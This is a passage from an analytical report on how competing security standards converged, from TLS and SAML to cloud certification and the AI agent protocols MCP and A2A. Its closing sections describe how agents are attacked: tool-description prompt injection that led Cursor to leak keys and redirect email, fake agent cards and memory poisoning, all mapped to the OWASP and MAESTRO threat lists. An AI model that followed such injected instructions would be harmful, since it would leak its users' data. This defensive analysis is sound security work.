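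The split created extra work for customers. Chen (2003), in *The Best ID Plan?*, advised companies to examine both approaches before committing to either, and reported that many were running trials of both. Vendors also expected extra work. In Nextgov's *Found in translation* (2005), Patrick Harding of Ping Identity predicted that vendors of SAML 2.0 products would most likely support WS-Federation too, so they could connect with Microsoft's forthcoming login software for Windows Server.

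The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, built a gateway. Its *Technical Approach for the Authentication Service Component* puts a "scheme translator" between login protocols. Suppose a citizen logs in through a bank that uses one protocol and wants to reach a federal website that uses another:

1. The bank checks the citizen's password and sends a signed assertion to the translator.
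2. The translator verifies the bank's signature and writes an equivalent assertion in the website's protocol.
3. The translator signs the new assertion, and the website accepts it because it trusts the translator.

With a gateway translating between them, the bank and the website can both keep their software, but they have to trust the gateway. An attacker who takes it over can pose as anyone whose login passes through it. A gateway also cannot translate a feature that only one protocol has. Translation worked well here because both protocols conveyed much the same information about a user.

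Large buyers gradually reduced the need for translation. IBM joined the Liberty Alliance in October 2004. Taft's *IBM Joins Liberty Alliance* (2004) cites sources who attributed the move to a large contract with the phone company Orange's French unit, which required Liberty compliance. The GSA's login program adopted SAML 2.0 in September 2007, and its managers told Route Fifty that the program's testing had helped push vendors toward standard versions of the protocol (*GSA signs on with SAML*, 2007). Microsoft's customers also wanted SAML, and the company added SAML 2.0 to its own login server. Microsoft's *It's official* reports that the server passed tests with products from six other vendors, including tests of a profile for government use.

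WS-Federation never merged with SAML. Its supporters later proposed a separate OASIS committee for it, so the same neutral body ended up hosting both standards. Rivals accept a specification more easily once it moves to a neutral body, but that body cannot merge two specifications if their sponsors want to keep both.

### One card standard, several enforcers

The card brands could set security rules for merchants. Visa introduced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 2001, and Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB had their own programs. All of them required merchants and payment processors to protect card numbers, but a shop that accepted several brands might have to prove its compliance to each one separately. In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard aligned their rules in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the other brands endorsed. Its twelve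 requirements include installing firewalls, encrypting card data sent over public networks and limiting which employees can see it.

Card brands enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. Visa's rules bind the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank's contract requires the shop to follow PCI DSS. If the shop doesn't comply, Visa can penalize the bank, which recovers the money from the shop. After criminals stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than $13 million, and the banks collected it from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back. A shop can avoid these contracts only by refusing cards, which few can afford to do. Card brands could use the same contracts to set rules for payments by AI agents.

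In September 2006 the five card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard and approve the companies that assess merchants against it. The council was neutral among the brands but favored them over merchants, who could comment on drafts while the founders kept control.

Each brand also kept its own compliance program, with its own deadlines, penalties and merchant categories. Visa and Mastercard put a merchant in their top category if it handles more than six million of the brand's transactions a year, while the threshold is 2.5 million for American Express and one million for JCB. A large merchant still answers to several brands, but it can prepare one assessment against one shared standard. The shared standard removed most of the duplication, and no brand had to let a competitor discipline its merchants.

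### Who could force agreement

| | Web encryption | Login | Payment cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who mainly paid for the split** | Browser and server makers | Business customers and software vendors | Merchants and payment processors |
| **Who could force agreement** | Nobody | Large buyers, for their own suppliers | The card brands |
| **Who took over the text** | The IETF | OASIS | A council founded by the brands |
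| **How long it took** | 8 months from PCT to a shared starting text, 39 months to TLS 1.0 | 23 months from Liberty's first contribution to SAML 2.0 | About three years from Visa's program to a shared text, 21 more months to the council |

The browser companies settled on a base text sooner than the card brands did, even though nobody could force them to. They had a strong incentive, because a browser that could not connect securely to a shop was of little use for shopping. The card brands felt less urgency, since merchants paid for most of the duplicated work. But once the brands had agreed, their contracts could make merchants comply, whereas the IETF could only publish TLS and hope that software makers used it.

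The two software mergers seem to have depended more on a shared starting point than on force. TLS began as SSL 3.0, and Liberty and Shibboleth had both extended SAML. Microsoft accepted TLS, a lightly changed version of a rival's protocol, but kept WS-Federation when a merger would have interfered with its broader plans for web services.

### Looking beyond the successes

People remember TLS, SAML 2.0 and PCI DSS because they succeeded, so these cases could make mergers look more common than they are. A fairer test would start with lists and forecasts that people made before they knew the outcome.

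The TLS working group's charter, in IETF's *Transport Layer Security (tls)*, is one such list. It names the existing protocols SSL, PCT and SSH. TLS replaced SSL and PCT. In April 1997 Tatu Ylonen, the creator of SSH, which system administrators use to log in to remote computers, was still proposing changes that would let it use TLS for encryption. But SSH kept its own encryption, and the IETF standardized it separately. This separation did little harm, because web browsers rarely need to connect to SSH servers.

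*CCI-Based Web Security*, a 1990s conference paper, gives another early list, which includes DCE-Web, a security system that never caught on. The paper also argues for keeping several protocols, because if someone finds a catastrophic weakness in one, users can quickly switch to another. With a single standard, users lose that option, and a flaw in TLS can now affect most of the web at once.

The forecasts for login standards were only partly right. In July 2003, Chen quoted Eric Norlin of Ping Identity, a Liberty member, who expected Liberty and WS-Federation to converge. IBM's Arvind Krishna also thought that IBM and Microsoft would have to compromise at some point. Products came to support both standards, but the specifications stayed separate. A year after SAML 2.0 was approved, Morgan noted that people kept inventing new ways to log in to websites, and wondered whether SAML's documents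 were too long or the standard too complicated.

The most awkward case is Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), a protocol for paying by card online, because its rival designs merged but hardly anyone used the result. Visa and Microsoft had backed one design and Mastercard, IBM and Netscape another, and in 1996 the two camps agreed on a common one. SET had more powerful sponsors than TLS, but Visa and Mastercard, two of the card brands that later imposed PCI DSS, could not get the public to adopt it. Fox writes that SSL "decisively derailed" SET because SSL was simple, came from the market leader and was ready when people wanted to start shopping online.

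Rival protocols therefore merged into a single text less often than the famous cases suggest. Some fell out of use, others survived in separate uses, and WS-Federation and SAML coexisted through gateways and products that supported both. None of the splits left users with requirements that no product could meet. This wider sample still leaves out schemes that never reached a standards body or the trade press, and it comes from markets where no company could make a rival's protocol illegal.

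## 2003–2026: where national rules kept security standards apart

Unlike Netscape and Microsoft, governments can ban products that don't follow their standards. China tried this with wireless equipment in 2003. France later set ownership rules for companies that want its top cloud security label, and argued for similar rules across the EU.

Some of these disputes are about technique, and a company can comply by changing its product, for example by adding a second encryption method. Others are about control, and changing the product is not enough because the company would need different owners, a different home country or a foreign government's permission.

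### A secret cipher for wireless networks

By 2001 researchers had broken WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, began work on a replacement called 802.11i. Before it was finished, China published its own national standard, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), in 2003.

The two standards differ in how a laptop and a network verify each other's identity. In an office that uses 802.11i, the access point (the network's radio) passes the laptop's login to a separate server. The laptop and the server prove their identities to each other and derive a shared key, which the server gives to the access point. The laptop and the access point then exchange four messages to confirm that both have the key and create new keys for the session. Ellinger (2006) lists this four-way handshake among the main parts of 802.11i,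 along with encryption based on AES, a published cipher that anyone can use.

Under WAPI, the laptop and the access point each hold a certificate. The access point sends both to a central server, which checks them and returns the results. The laptop can therefore check the access point's own certificate, while in 802.11i it trusts the access point because the server has given the access point the key. WAPI then encrypts the traffic with a cipher called SMS4.

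Engineers could have built both login methods into one device. The SMS4 cipher was a bigger problem, because the Chinese government kept it secret and gave only eleven Chinese companies access to it. This secrecy turned a technical choice into a dispute over control, since no foreign manufacturer could comply by itself. To sell in China, it would have had to work with one of these companies, possibly a competitor, and probably share technical details of its products. Foreign cryptographers also could not check the cipher for mistakes or a back door.

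### The mandate and the ISO vote

China planned to require WAPI in all Wi-Fi equipment sold there from December 2003, then postponed the deadline to 1 June 2004. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative objected in a joint letter, and in April China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely.

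China then asked ISO to adopt WAPI as an international standard, in competition with 802.11i. EE Times reported in 2005 that the Chinese delegation had walked out of a meeting in Germany, accusing ISO of favoring the American-backed scheme. According to the Linux kernel documentation, China argued that its proposal let each country choose a cipher, and that SMS4 was only one option, for use in China. That choice would have answered other countries' concerns about their own networks, but it would not have helped foreign companies that wanted to sell in China.

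ISO's members rejected WAPI in March 2006. InformationWeek reported that 22 percent of voters supported WAPI and 86 percent supported 802.11i, and that the lack of openness about WAPI's security protocols was a major concern among them. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* counts eight of 25 members in favor, or 32 percent. China had declassified SMS4 that January, but in November Ellinger noted that the cryptographic implementation was still unpublished.

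The Chinese group behind WAPI disputed the result, alleging a plot led by Intel and the IEEE and claiming to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE misled ISO, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reports that China decided to keep using WAPI at home. China resubmitted WAPI to ISO in 2009 and withdrew it in 2011.

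Phone makers ended up supporting both standards. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China had no Wi-Fi, but the version it released there in 2010 had both. Manufacturers had to do some extra engineering and testing, but most users could ignore WAPI because ordinary Wi-Fi security remained common in China. WAPI's cipher eventually had more success than the protocol, when ISO added the cipher to its encryption standard in 2021 under the name SM4.

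### What trade law requires

The American objection had some basis in trade law. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, in force since 1995, governments must base mandatory technical rules on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished, and the rules must restrict trade no more than necessary. But a government may depart from the standard if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security. The agreement lists climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as possible reasons to depart from a standard.

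China had a reasonable defense. The international Wi-Fi standard in force in 2003 still relied on WEP, which was plainly ineffective, and the IEEE did not approve 802.11i until 24 June 2004, three weeks after China's postponed deadline. A US complaint would not have been easy to win, because the WTO's Appellate Body had ruled in a 2002 dispute over sardine labeling that the complaining country must prove that the international standard is effective and appropriate. China would have had more trouble showing that its secret cipher restricted trade no more than necessary. The United States never brought a case, so no WTO panel decided the question.

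The agreement probably helps explain why China cared so much about the ISO vote. If ISO had adopted WAPI, China could have revived its mandate and based it on an international standard.

The agreement also covers goods but not services, and it excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, which come under a separate agreement. These limits matter for newer technology such as cloud computing, because most cloud security rules concern services and many apply to government purchases.

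### Three ways to approve a cloud service

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Most AI agents run on their servers, so a rule that excludes a cloud company can also affect the agents it hosts. The United States, Germany and France each have a security scheme for cloud services.

The US program, FedRAMP, began in 2011. A provider implements controls from NIST's SP 800-53, more than 300 of them at the moderate level, and an independent assessor tests them. Once one federal agency has authorized the service, other agencies can reuse the evidence.

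Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5:2026)*, the latest version has 168 criteria in 17 domains, and independent auditors can attest that a provider meets them. SecNumCloud, the scheme run by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has similar technical requirements but adds conditions on who owns and controls the provider.

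| | FedRAMP | C5 | SecNumCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access control, encryption, logging, incident response** | Required | Required | Required |
| **Who checks** | An independent assessor, then a federal agency | An independent auditor | An approved evaluator, then ANSSI |
| **Where data must stay** | Where US jurisdiction applies, at the highest level | The provider discloses the location | In the EU |
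| **Foreign ownership** | No general limit | No limit | Capped for owners outside the EU |
| **Foreign law** | No general protection required | The provider discloses which law applies | The service must be protected from non-EU law |

A mapping works well for the first row. If a provider has shown a FedRAMP assessor that it records every action by its administrators, it can reuse most of that evidence for a C5 audit. The assessors may still want different tests, but that is the kind of duplication Common Criteria members set out to reduce.

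Version 3.2 of France's security scheme for cloud providers, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), mainly adds protections against non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A shareholder based outside the EU may hold at most 24 percent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent.

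France is mainly worried about American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Paris. Germany's C5 deals with this through disclosure. According to AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*, providers report where they store data and which courts have jurisdiction, and customers decide whether they can accept that.

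Encryption solves part of the problem. If a French ministry encrypts its files and keeps the keys, an American provider can hand over only unreadable data. But an AI agent generally has to read files to work on them, and encryption doesn't help if a foreign government orders the provider to cut off a customer. ANSSI's leaflet on SecNumCloud presents protection from foreign law as a combination of measures, including technical isolation and limits on who may operate the service.

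Showing that two standards have equivalent controls does not change a cloud provider's nationality. The French government said in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale that it had not recognized C5 as equivalent to SecNumCloud, and that any offer from Amazon's cloud business would need its own SecNumCloud evaluation, including the part on foreign law. A foreign company can instead license its technology to a European-owned business that seeks the French label, as Google did with S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales. This arrangement is a little like a gateway between legal systems, but the foreign company gives up control of the service.

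France's approach is unusual even in Europe. A survey of 19 EU countries, described in Cullen International's *Only a few national cloud schemes include sovereignty and data residency requirements* (2026), found such requirements in only a few schemes. Their conditions vary and include ownership caps and requirements for headquarters in the EU.

### The dispute over a European cloud scheme

The EU hoped to replace such national schemes with a single certificate. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) in December 2020. According to the EUISS, an EU foreign policy research institute, the dispute that followed arose from American laws on access to data, which led some governments to call for a "sovereignty" requirement. France was its leading supporter. The Netherlands and several other countries worried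 about losing access to good American services and closing the market.

Politics shaped the drafts of the EU's cloud certification scheme. ENISA's *EUCS Cloud Services Certification Scheme* (2023) included an annex on protecting European data from unlawful access. A draft from March 2024 dropped the sovereignty criteria. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, objected in *Changes to the EU Cloud Services Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* that dropping them put Europeans' data at risk and favored overseas providers. It also argued that the criteria would encourage European cloud services, so its members had a commercial interest in keeping them. By May 2025 the scheme was on hold, according to Eurosmart's *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations*.

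Work on the technical requirements continued without a political agreement. The BSI published the new C5 in April 2026 and aligned it with the "substantial" level of the draft EUCS, which was derived from the previous C5. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* describes the new C5 as a German interpretation of the European scheme. Germany was in effect using the agreed technical part of the scheme before the EU adopted it.

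The BSI put its questions about foreign dependence in a separate, non-binding document, the Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A). In heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, the European cloud companies' association CISPE complains that C3A does not protect customers from US law and cements their dependence on the largest technology companies.

The European Commission proposed a similar separation for the whole EU. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reports that a January 2026 proposal would limit certification schemes to technical risks. In June, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) put sovereignty in a separate framework, on the grounds that certification is "not suited" to concerns beyond technical security. The Commission also announced that work on the EUCS would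 resume.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels:

1. At level 1, the provider must be established in the EU and keep customers' data there unless a public customer asks otherwise. Foreign owners are generally allowed.
2. At level 2, foreign owners are still allowed, but an auditor must accept that legal, technical and organizational measures prevent foreign access to the data and foreign disruption of the service.
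3. At level 3, foreign owners may not control the provider unless the Commission has approved their country. Staff must be EU citizens.
4. At level 4, there is no exception for approved countries, and foreign companies may not have effective control over the provider's software either.

An American company might reach level 2 through technical changes to how it builds and runs its service, although auditors will have to decide whether any measure can really prevent access under the CLOUD Act. Level 3 depends on who controls the company, so it would need new owners or a decision by the Commission about the United States. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen conceded that the highest levels would be very difficult for American companies while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

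Chinese-owned providers would have trouble meeting even level 1. Foreign-controlled providers must guarantee that their home country has no law requiring them to report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws to the government within two days.

Public bodies would have to buy cloud services of at least level 1, and of levels 2 to 4 for activities that matter to public order. Suppose Northfold wants to sell its coding agent to a German ministry that needs a level 2 service. Data generated through that service could not be used to train an AI system operated by a foreign company, so if Northfold's agent uses an American model, the model's developer could not train it on the ministry's sessions.

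The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several European stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce Europe's dependence on a few foreign providers. Warso and Irion's criticism seems stronger for most purchases, because the lower two levels remain open to American companies and, according to Mondaq, account for most public demand.

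In November 2026 the proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies. The EU had not adopted the EUCS, almost six years after the first draft. Under the proposal, national schemes would count towards levels 2 to 4 until the EUCS is adopted, so C5 and SecNumCloud could both serve as proof of technical security even though France does not treat them as equivalent.

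Public buyers can also apply sovereignty criteria without a law requiring them. The European Commission used its own criteria to evaluate bidders for a €180 million cloud contract, which it awarded to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

### How device labels became portable

Agreeing on a security standard was easier for consumer devices such as smart lamps and home routers. Many came with the same default password, and some never received security updates. ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 303 645 in summer 2020, building on a British code of practice. Traficom, the Finnish communications agency, helped draft the standard and based its own security label on it. Traficom's *International cooperation helps Finnish businesses enter market secure smart devices* calls it the first official standard for consumer device security.

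Singapore used the same standard but divided its label into four levels. Level 1 covers the three most basic requirements: no shared default passwords, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and software updates. Each further level adds testing and assessment, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. A country can therefore decide how much evidence to demand without rewriting the requirements, much as the Common Criteria separated functions from assurance.

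The shared base made recognition agreements fairly simple. Finland and Singapore signed the first, under which eight products from Signify and Polar received Singapore's label and seven ASUS routers received Finland's, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and Germany Sign Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels* (2022). Germany signed an agreement with Singapore in October 2022. Two years later, Germany signed a further agreement with Singapore and South Korea signed its first, according to the agency's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024).

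The agreements match foreign labels to different levels of Singapore's scheme. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, Finland's label and the basic level of South Korea's certificate correspond to level 3 and above, while Germany's label corresponds to level 2 and above. Germany's label probably ranks lower because it relies on the manufacturer's own declaration. With this matching, the countries could recognize each other's labels without first agreeing on how strict a label should be.

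Recognition has continued to spread. Singapore signed an agreement with Japan in March 2026, though *Singapore and Japan cooperate on IoT security labelling* (Rogerson, 2026) describes a streamlined application for the second label rather than automatic acceptance. The UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers* lists nine countries in a new Global Cyber Security Labelling Initiative. Singapore's scheme led to an ISO project on a common framework for such labels, according to an interview in Cybersecurity Magazine.

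But Finland closed its labeling scheme, and the first agreement, between Finland and Singapore, ended on 1 August 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Mandatory EU cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment took effect the same day, so a voluntary label had less to add. The harmonised standard for those rules is EN 18031 rather than the older EN 303 645, so a foreign label based on EN 303 645 does not give a product the presumption that it meets EU law. Recognition between voluntary schemes can therefore lose much of its value when one side turns its requirements into law.

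### Disputes over technique and disputes over control

The three cases mostly support the idea that governments settle disputes over technique more easily than disputes over control. Close political ties don't explain the pattern. France and Germany share a single market and much of their law, yet France does not accept Germany's cloud attestation as equivalent to its own. Germany and Singapore have much weaker legal ties but recognize each other's device labels. Little is at stake if a foreign agency misjudges a smart lamp, whereas a government that stores its files with a foreign company may depend on that company for years.

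The device case is weaker evidence than it looks, because no government tried to restrict who could own a lamp manufacturer. It shows that countries can agree when control is not in dispute, but not how to settle a dispute over control. WAPI is also an imperfect comparison. The United States used trade pressure to get China to suspend the WAPI mandate, so a dispute over control can end when one side has enough leverage. China also kept WAPI after it had published the cipher and foreign companies could build the protocol themselves. By then, the split meant a second protocol in each phone but no longer made foreign manufacturers depend on a Chinese partner.

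If every long dispute counted as a dispute over control, the pattern would be true by definition. Asking whether a company can comply by changing its product helps to avoid this, because officials can answer that question before they know how negotiations will end. For the cloud, it was clear as soon as France introduced its ownership caps in 2022 that changing the product would not be enough.

The most promising approach in these cases is to put rules on control in a separate document. Common Criteria members did this by letting each government refuse foreign certificates for classified systems, and the European Commission now proposes something similar for the cloud. If EU governments move ownership rules to another law and then adopt a purely technical EUCS, cloud companies could use one security certificate across the EU, although some still could not sell to the most sensitive customers.

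## 2024–2025: the first agent protocols and security frameworks

Ownership and nationality mattered much less for the first AI agent protocols, because their creators wanted as many other companies as possible to use them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Connecting ten agents to twenty tools might take 200 separate connectors without a shared protocol. With MCP, each agent and tool has to support only that protocol. As Katz and Shapiro would have expected, MCP grew quickly once it caught on. According to the founding announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which took over MCP, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers within about a year, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol.

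### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

Suppose the American bank wants Northfold's coding agent to search its bug tracker. The bank sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the tracker's functions as tools. Northfold's software contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server on the model's behalf. In the November 2025 version of the protocol, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* illustrates with sample requests, they proceed as follows:

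1. The client sends an "initialize" request with its name, its version of MCP and the optional features it supports. The server replies with its own features. It may also issue a session number, which the client must attach to every later request.
2. The client asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool expects.
3. Northfold's software shows these descriptions to the model along with the engineer's request. The model picks the search tool and writes the search terms.
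4. The client sends a "call" request with the tool's name and the search terms. The server searches the tracker and returns the matching bug reports, which the software adds to the text the model is reading.

A revision in July 2026 dropped the opening exchange, so each request now carries that information itself.

These rules set the format of every message, but they can't ensure that the text inside is harmless. In steps 2 and 4, the model reads text that someone outside Northfold wrote, which makes prompt injection possible.

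### Optional logins

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes what they may do. Anthropic left both out of the core of the first Model Context Protocol specification (2024) and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. Northfold might therefore have had to write different login code for each customer.

Model Context Protocol (2025) lists authorization based on OAuth 2.1 among the changes in a new version released in March 2025. OAuth lets people give a program limited access to an account without giving it their password. When Northfold's client first contacts the bank's server, the server refuses the request and directs the client to the bank's login service. The engineer logs in and approves access. The login service then gives the client a token that temporarily permits certain actions, and the client sends it with each request.

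Authorization was optional under the March rules of the Model Context Protocol, and the OAuth procedure applied only to connections over the web. Programs running on the user's own computer were supposed to get their credentials from that computer instead. The June version kept authorization optional but required clients that used OAuth to name the server they wanted a token for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to use the token elsewhere.

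MCP made authorization optional, so a server holding a bank's source code could skip it and still correctly claim to follow the protocol, just as a public weather service could. There is good reason to allow the option, since a weather service doesn't need to know who is asking, and a web login makes little sense for a program that never leaves an engineer's laptop.

OAuth also can't verify that a tool's description is true, though it can keep strangers out of the bank's tracker. The March version let servers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest operator can falsify those labels as easily as the descriptions.

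### How A2A connects agents

Google released A2A in April 2025 for agents that delegate work to each other. Suppose Northfold's agent has repaired some code and wants a testing company's agent to check it. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, describe how the protocol worked at its release:

1. Northfold's agent downloads the other agent's Agent Card, a public file at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the kind of authentication it requires.
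2. Northfold's agent sends a message describing the job, with a unique task number.
3. The testing agent either reports its progress as it works or returns the finished task in one reply. If it needs more information, Northfold's agent sends another message with the same task number.
4. The testing agent delivers its results, such as a file of test reports, as "artifacts".

A2A had a place for authentication from the start, while MCP's first version had none. But an agent's owner wrote its card, and Huang and Habler warned that an attacker could publish a fake card with a trusted company's name and logo, then collect whatever other agents sent. They also thought an attacker might force two agents back to an older, weaker version of A2A, as attackers had once forced browsers back to SSL 2.0. Their suggestions included signed cards and a public log where agents could check them. In July 2025,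 version 0.3 of A2A added optional card signing. A2A also left each server to decide what an authenticated caller could do.

MCP and A2A work at different layers, so Northfold doesn't have to choose between them. The testing agent can receive its job through A2A and run its tools through MCP. Other protocols overlapped more. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol served much the same purpose as A2A, and in August 2025 its developers agreed to merge it into A2A.

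New protocols kept appearing. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists seven besides MCP and A2A, three of which share the abbreviation ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that a "land grab" was under way. The list exaggerates the rivalry, because some of the protocols have different uses. One ACP connects coding agents to code editors, and another is for commerce.

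### A tool description that steals data

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed in its *MCP Security Notification* how an attacker could exploit the second step of an MCP exchange. The attack used a tool that appeared only to add two numbers, but its description contained hidden instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, the agent sent the attacker's server the user's login keys and a settings file of the kind that often holds passwords for other services.

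Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call first, but the approval box showed a simplified version that hid the stolen data, so the user could not tell what they were approving.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted email server. This time the adding tool's description contained instructions about email, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the malicious tool, because the model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together. A server can also replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the user approves it.

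Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, using a digital fingerprint to detect changes to them, and restricting the flow of data between servers. The company sells software for the last of these, but the first two can be done without its help. The programmer Simon Willison saw the attack as another case of prompt injection. If he is right, honest tool descriptions would remove one way to inject instructions into the model but leave others, such as the bug reports that strangers submit to the bank's tracker.

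### Two ways to divide the threats

Security specialists had started listing such attacks before Invariant Labs published this one. In February 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a threat model by Ken Huang, a co-chair of its AI safety working groups. A threat model is a method for finding what could go wrong in a system before an attacker does. Huang (2025) wrote *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* for security engineers, AI researchers and developers, and argued that older methods did not cover agents' unpredictability or their interactions with one another.

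MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, its data, the software framework for building the agent, the servers it runs on, the monitoring tools, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. A team using it lists the threats to each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers. For example, an attacker might break into a server and plant false data in the agent's database, corrupting the next version of the model. The team then rates each threat by likelihood and impact and plans its defenses.

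OWASP also started publishing on agents in February 2025, but it sorted threats by what the attacker does. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the December update of its threat list, lists 17 threats for people who build and defend agents, with a series of questions to help them find the relevant ones. For instance, if an agent relies on stored memory, its developers should consider memory poisoning, in which an attacker might keep repeating a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent books chartered flights for free.

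OWASP considered using MAESTRO as its method but decided against it. It reasoned that formal methods can put newcomers off, and it wanted to focus on agents, whereas MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and machine learning threats. It still advised readers to consider MAESTRO for their own work. In *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely*, a newsletter article sympathetic to MAESTRO, Resilient Cyber expected some readers to groan at "yet another framework".

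In December 2025 OWASP condensed its work into a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent misuses or leaks access it has inherited |
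| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a tool, prompt or other part that the agent loads |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker gets the agent to run dangerous code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory changes its later behavior |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Fake messages mislead other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected systems |
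| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads someone to approve a harmful action |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it is doing or acts against its owner's wishes |

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed, and the reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Huang also contributed, and Habler was on the core team of OWASP's agent security project, so the two organizations were competing less than one might assume from the separate names. OWASP had already published a guide to multi-agent systems in April 2025 that combines its threat list with MAESTRO, according to TrustThink's *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025).

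### Classifying the stolen data

Suppose an engineer at the bank connects Northfold's agent to a free code-formatting tool whose description contains hidden instructions, and the agent leaks the bank's passwords. Each stage of the attack has a rough equivalent in the frameworks:

| Stage | OWASP's threat list | OWASP's Top 10 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer connects the malicious tool | T17 Supply Chain Compromise | ASI04 | Supply chain attack |
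| The model follows the hidden instructions | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | ASI01 | Agent goal manipulation |
| The agent reads the password file with a legitimate tool | T2 Tool Misuse | ASI02 | Agent tool misuse |
| The passwords reach the attacker | No separate threat | No separate category | Data leakage between layers |

The frameworks share the first three stages and give them similar names. They differ on the last because OWASP mostly treats data theft as a consequence of other threats. A team that used only OWASP's lists might concentrate on keeping malicious instructions out and pay less attention to stopping data from leaving, which would help even if the agent had already followed malicious instructions.

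OWASP's categories also overlap. The project leaders' launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), uses ASI01 for an attack in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and ASI04 for an attack involving GitHub's MCP server. *OWASP ASI02 Explained*, by the AI software auditor Zealynx, reports a malicious description under both ASI04, because of where it came from, and ASI02, because the agent failed to catch it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* lists it under ASI04. Northfold could receive one finding from one auditor and two from another for the same flaw, so its customers could not compare the reports by counting findings.

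MAESTRO has the bigger gap. It covers inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do, but not tool descriptions that contain instructions for the model. Huang published it two months before Invariant Labs described that attack, so the omission is understandable. OWASP had more time, and its T16 covers flaws in protocols such as MCP and recommends checking "tool metadata", which includes descriptions. The update still shows signs of haste. In the threat model chapter, OWASP says it has not added a supply chain threat because an older list covers the subject, but the chapter's table of threats includes one, T17.

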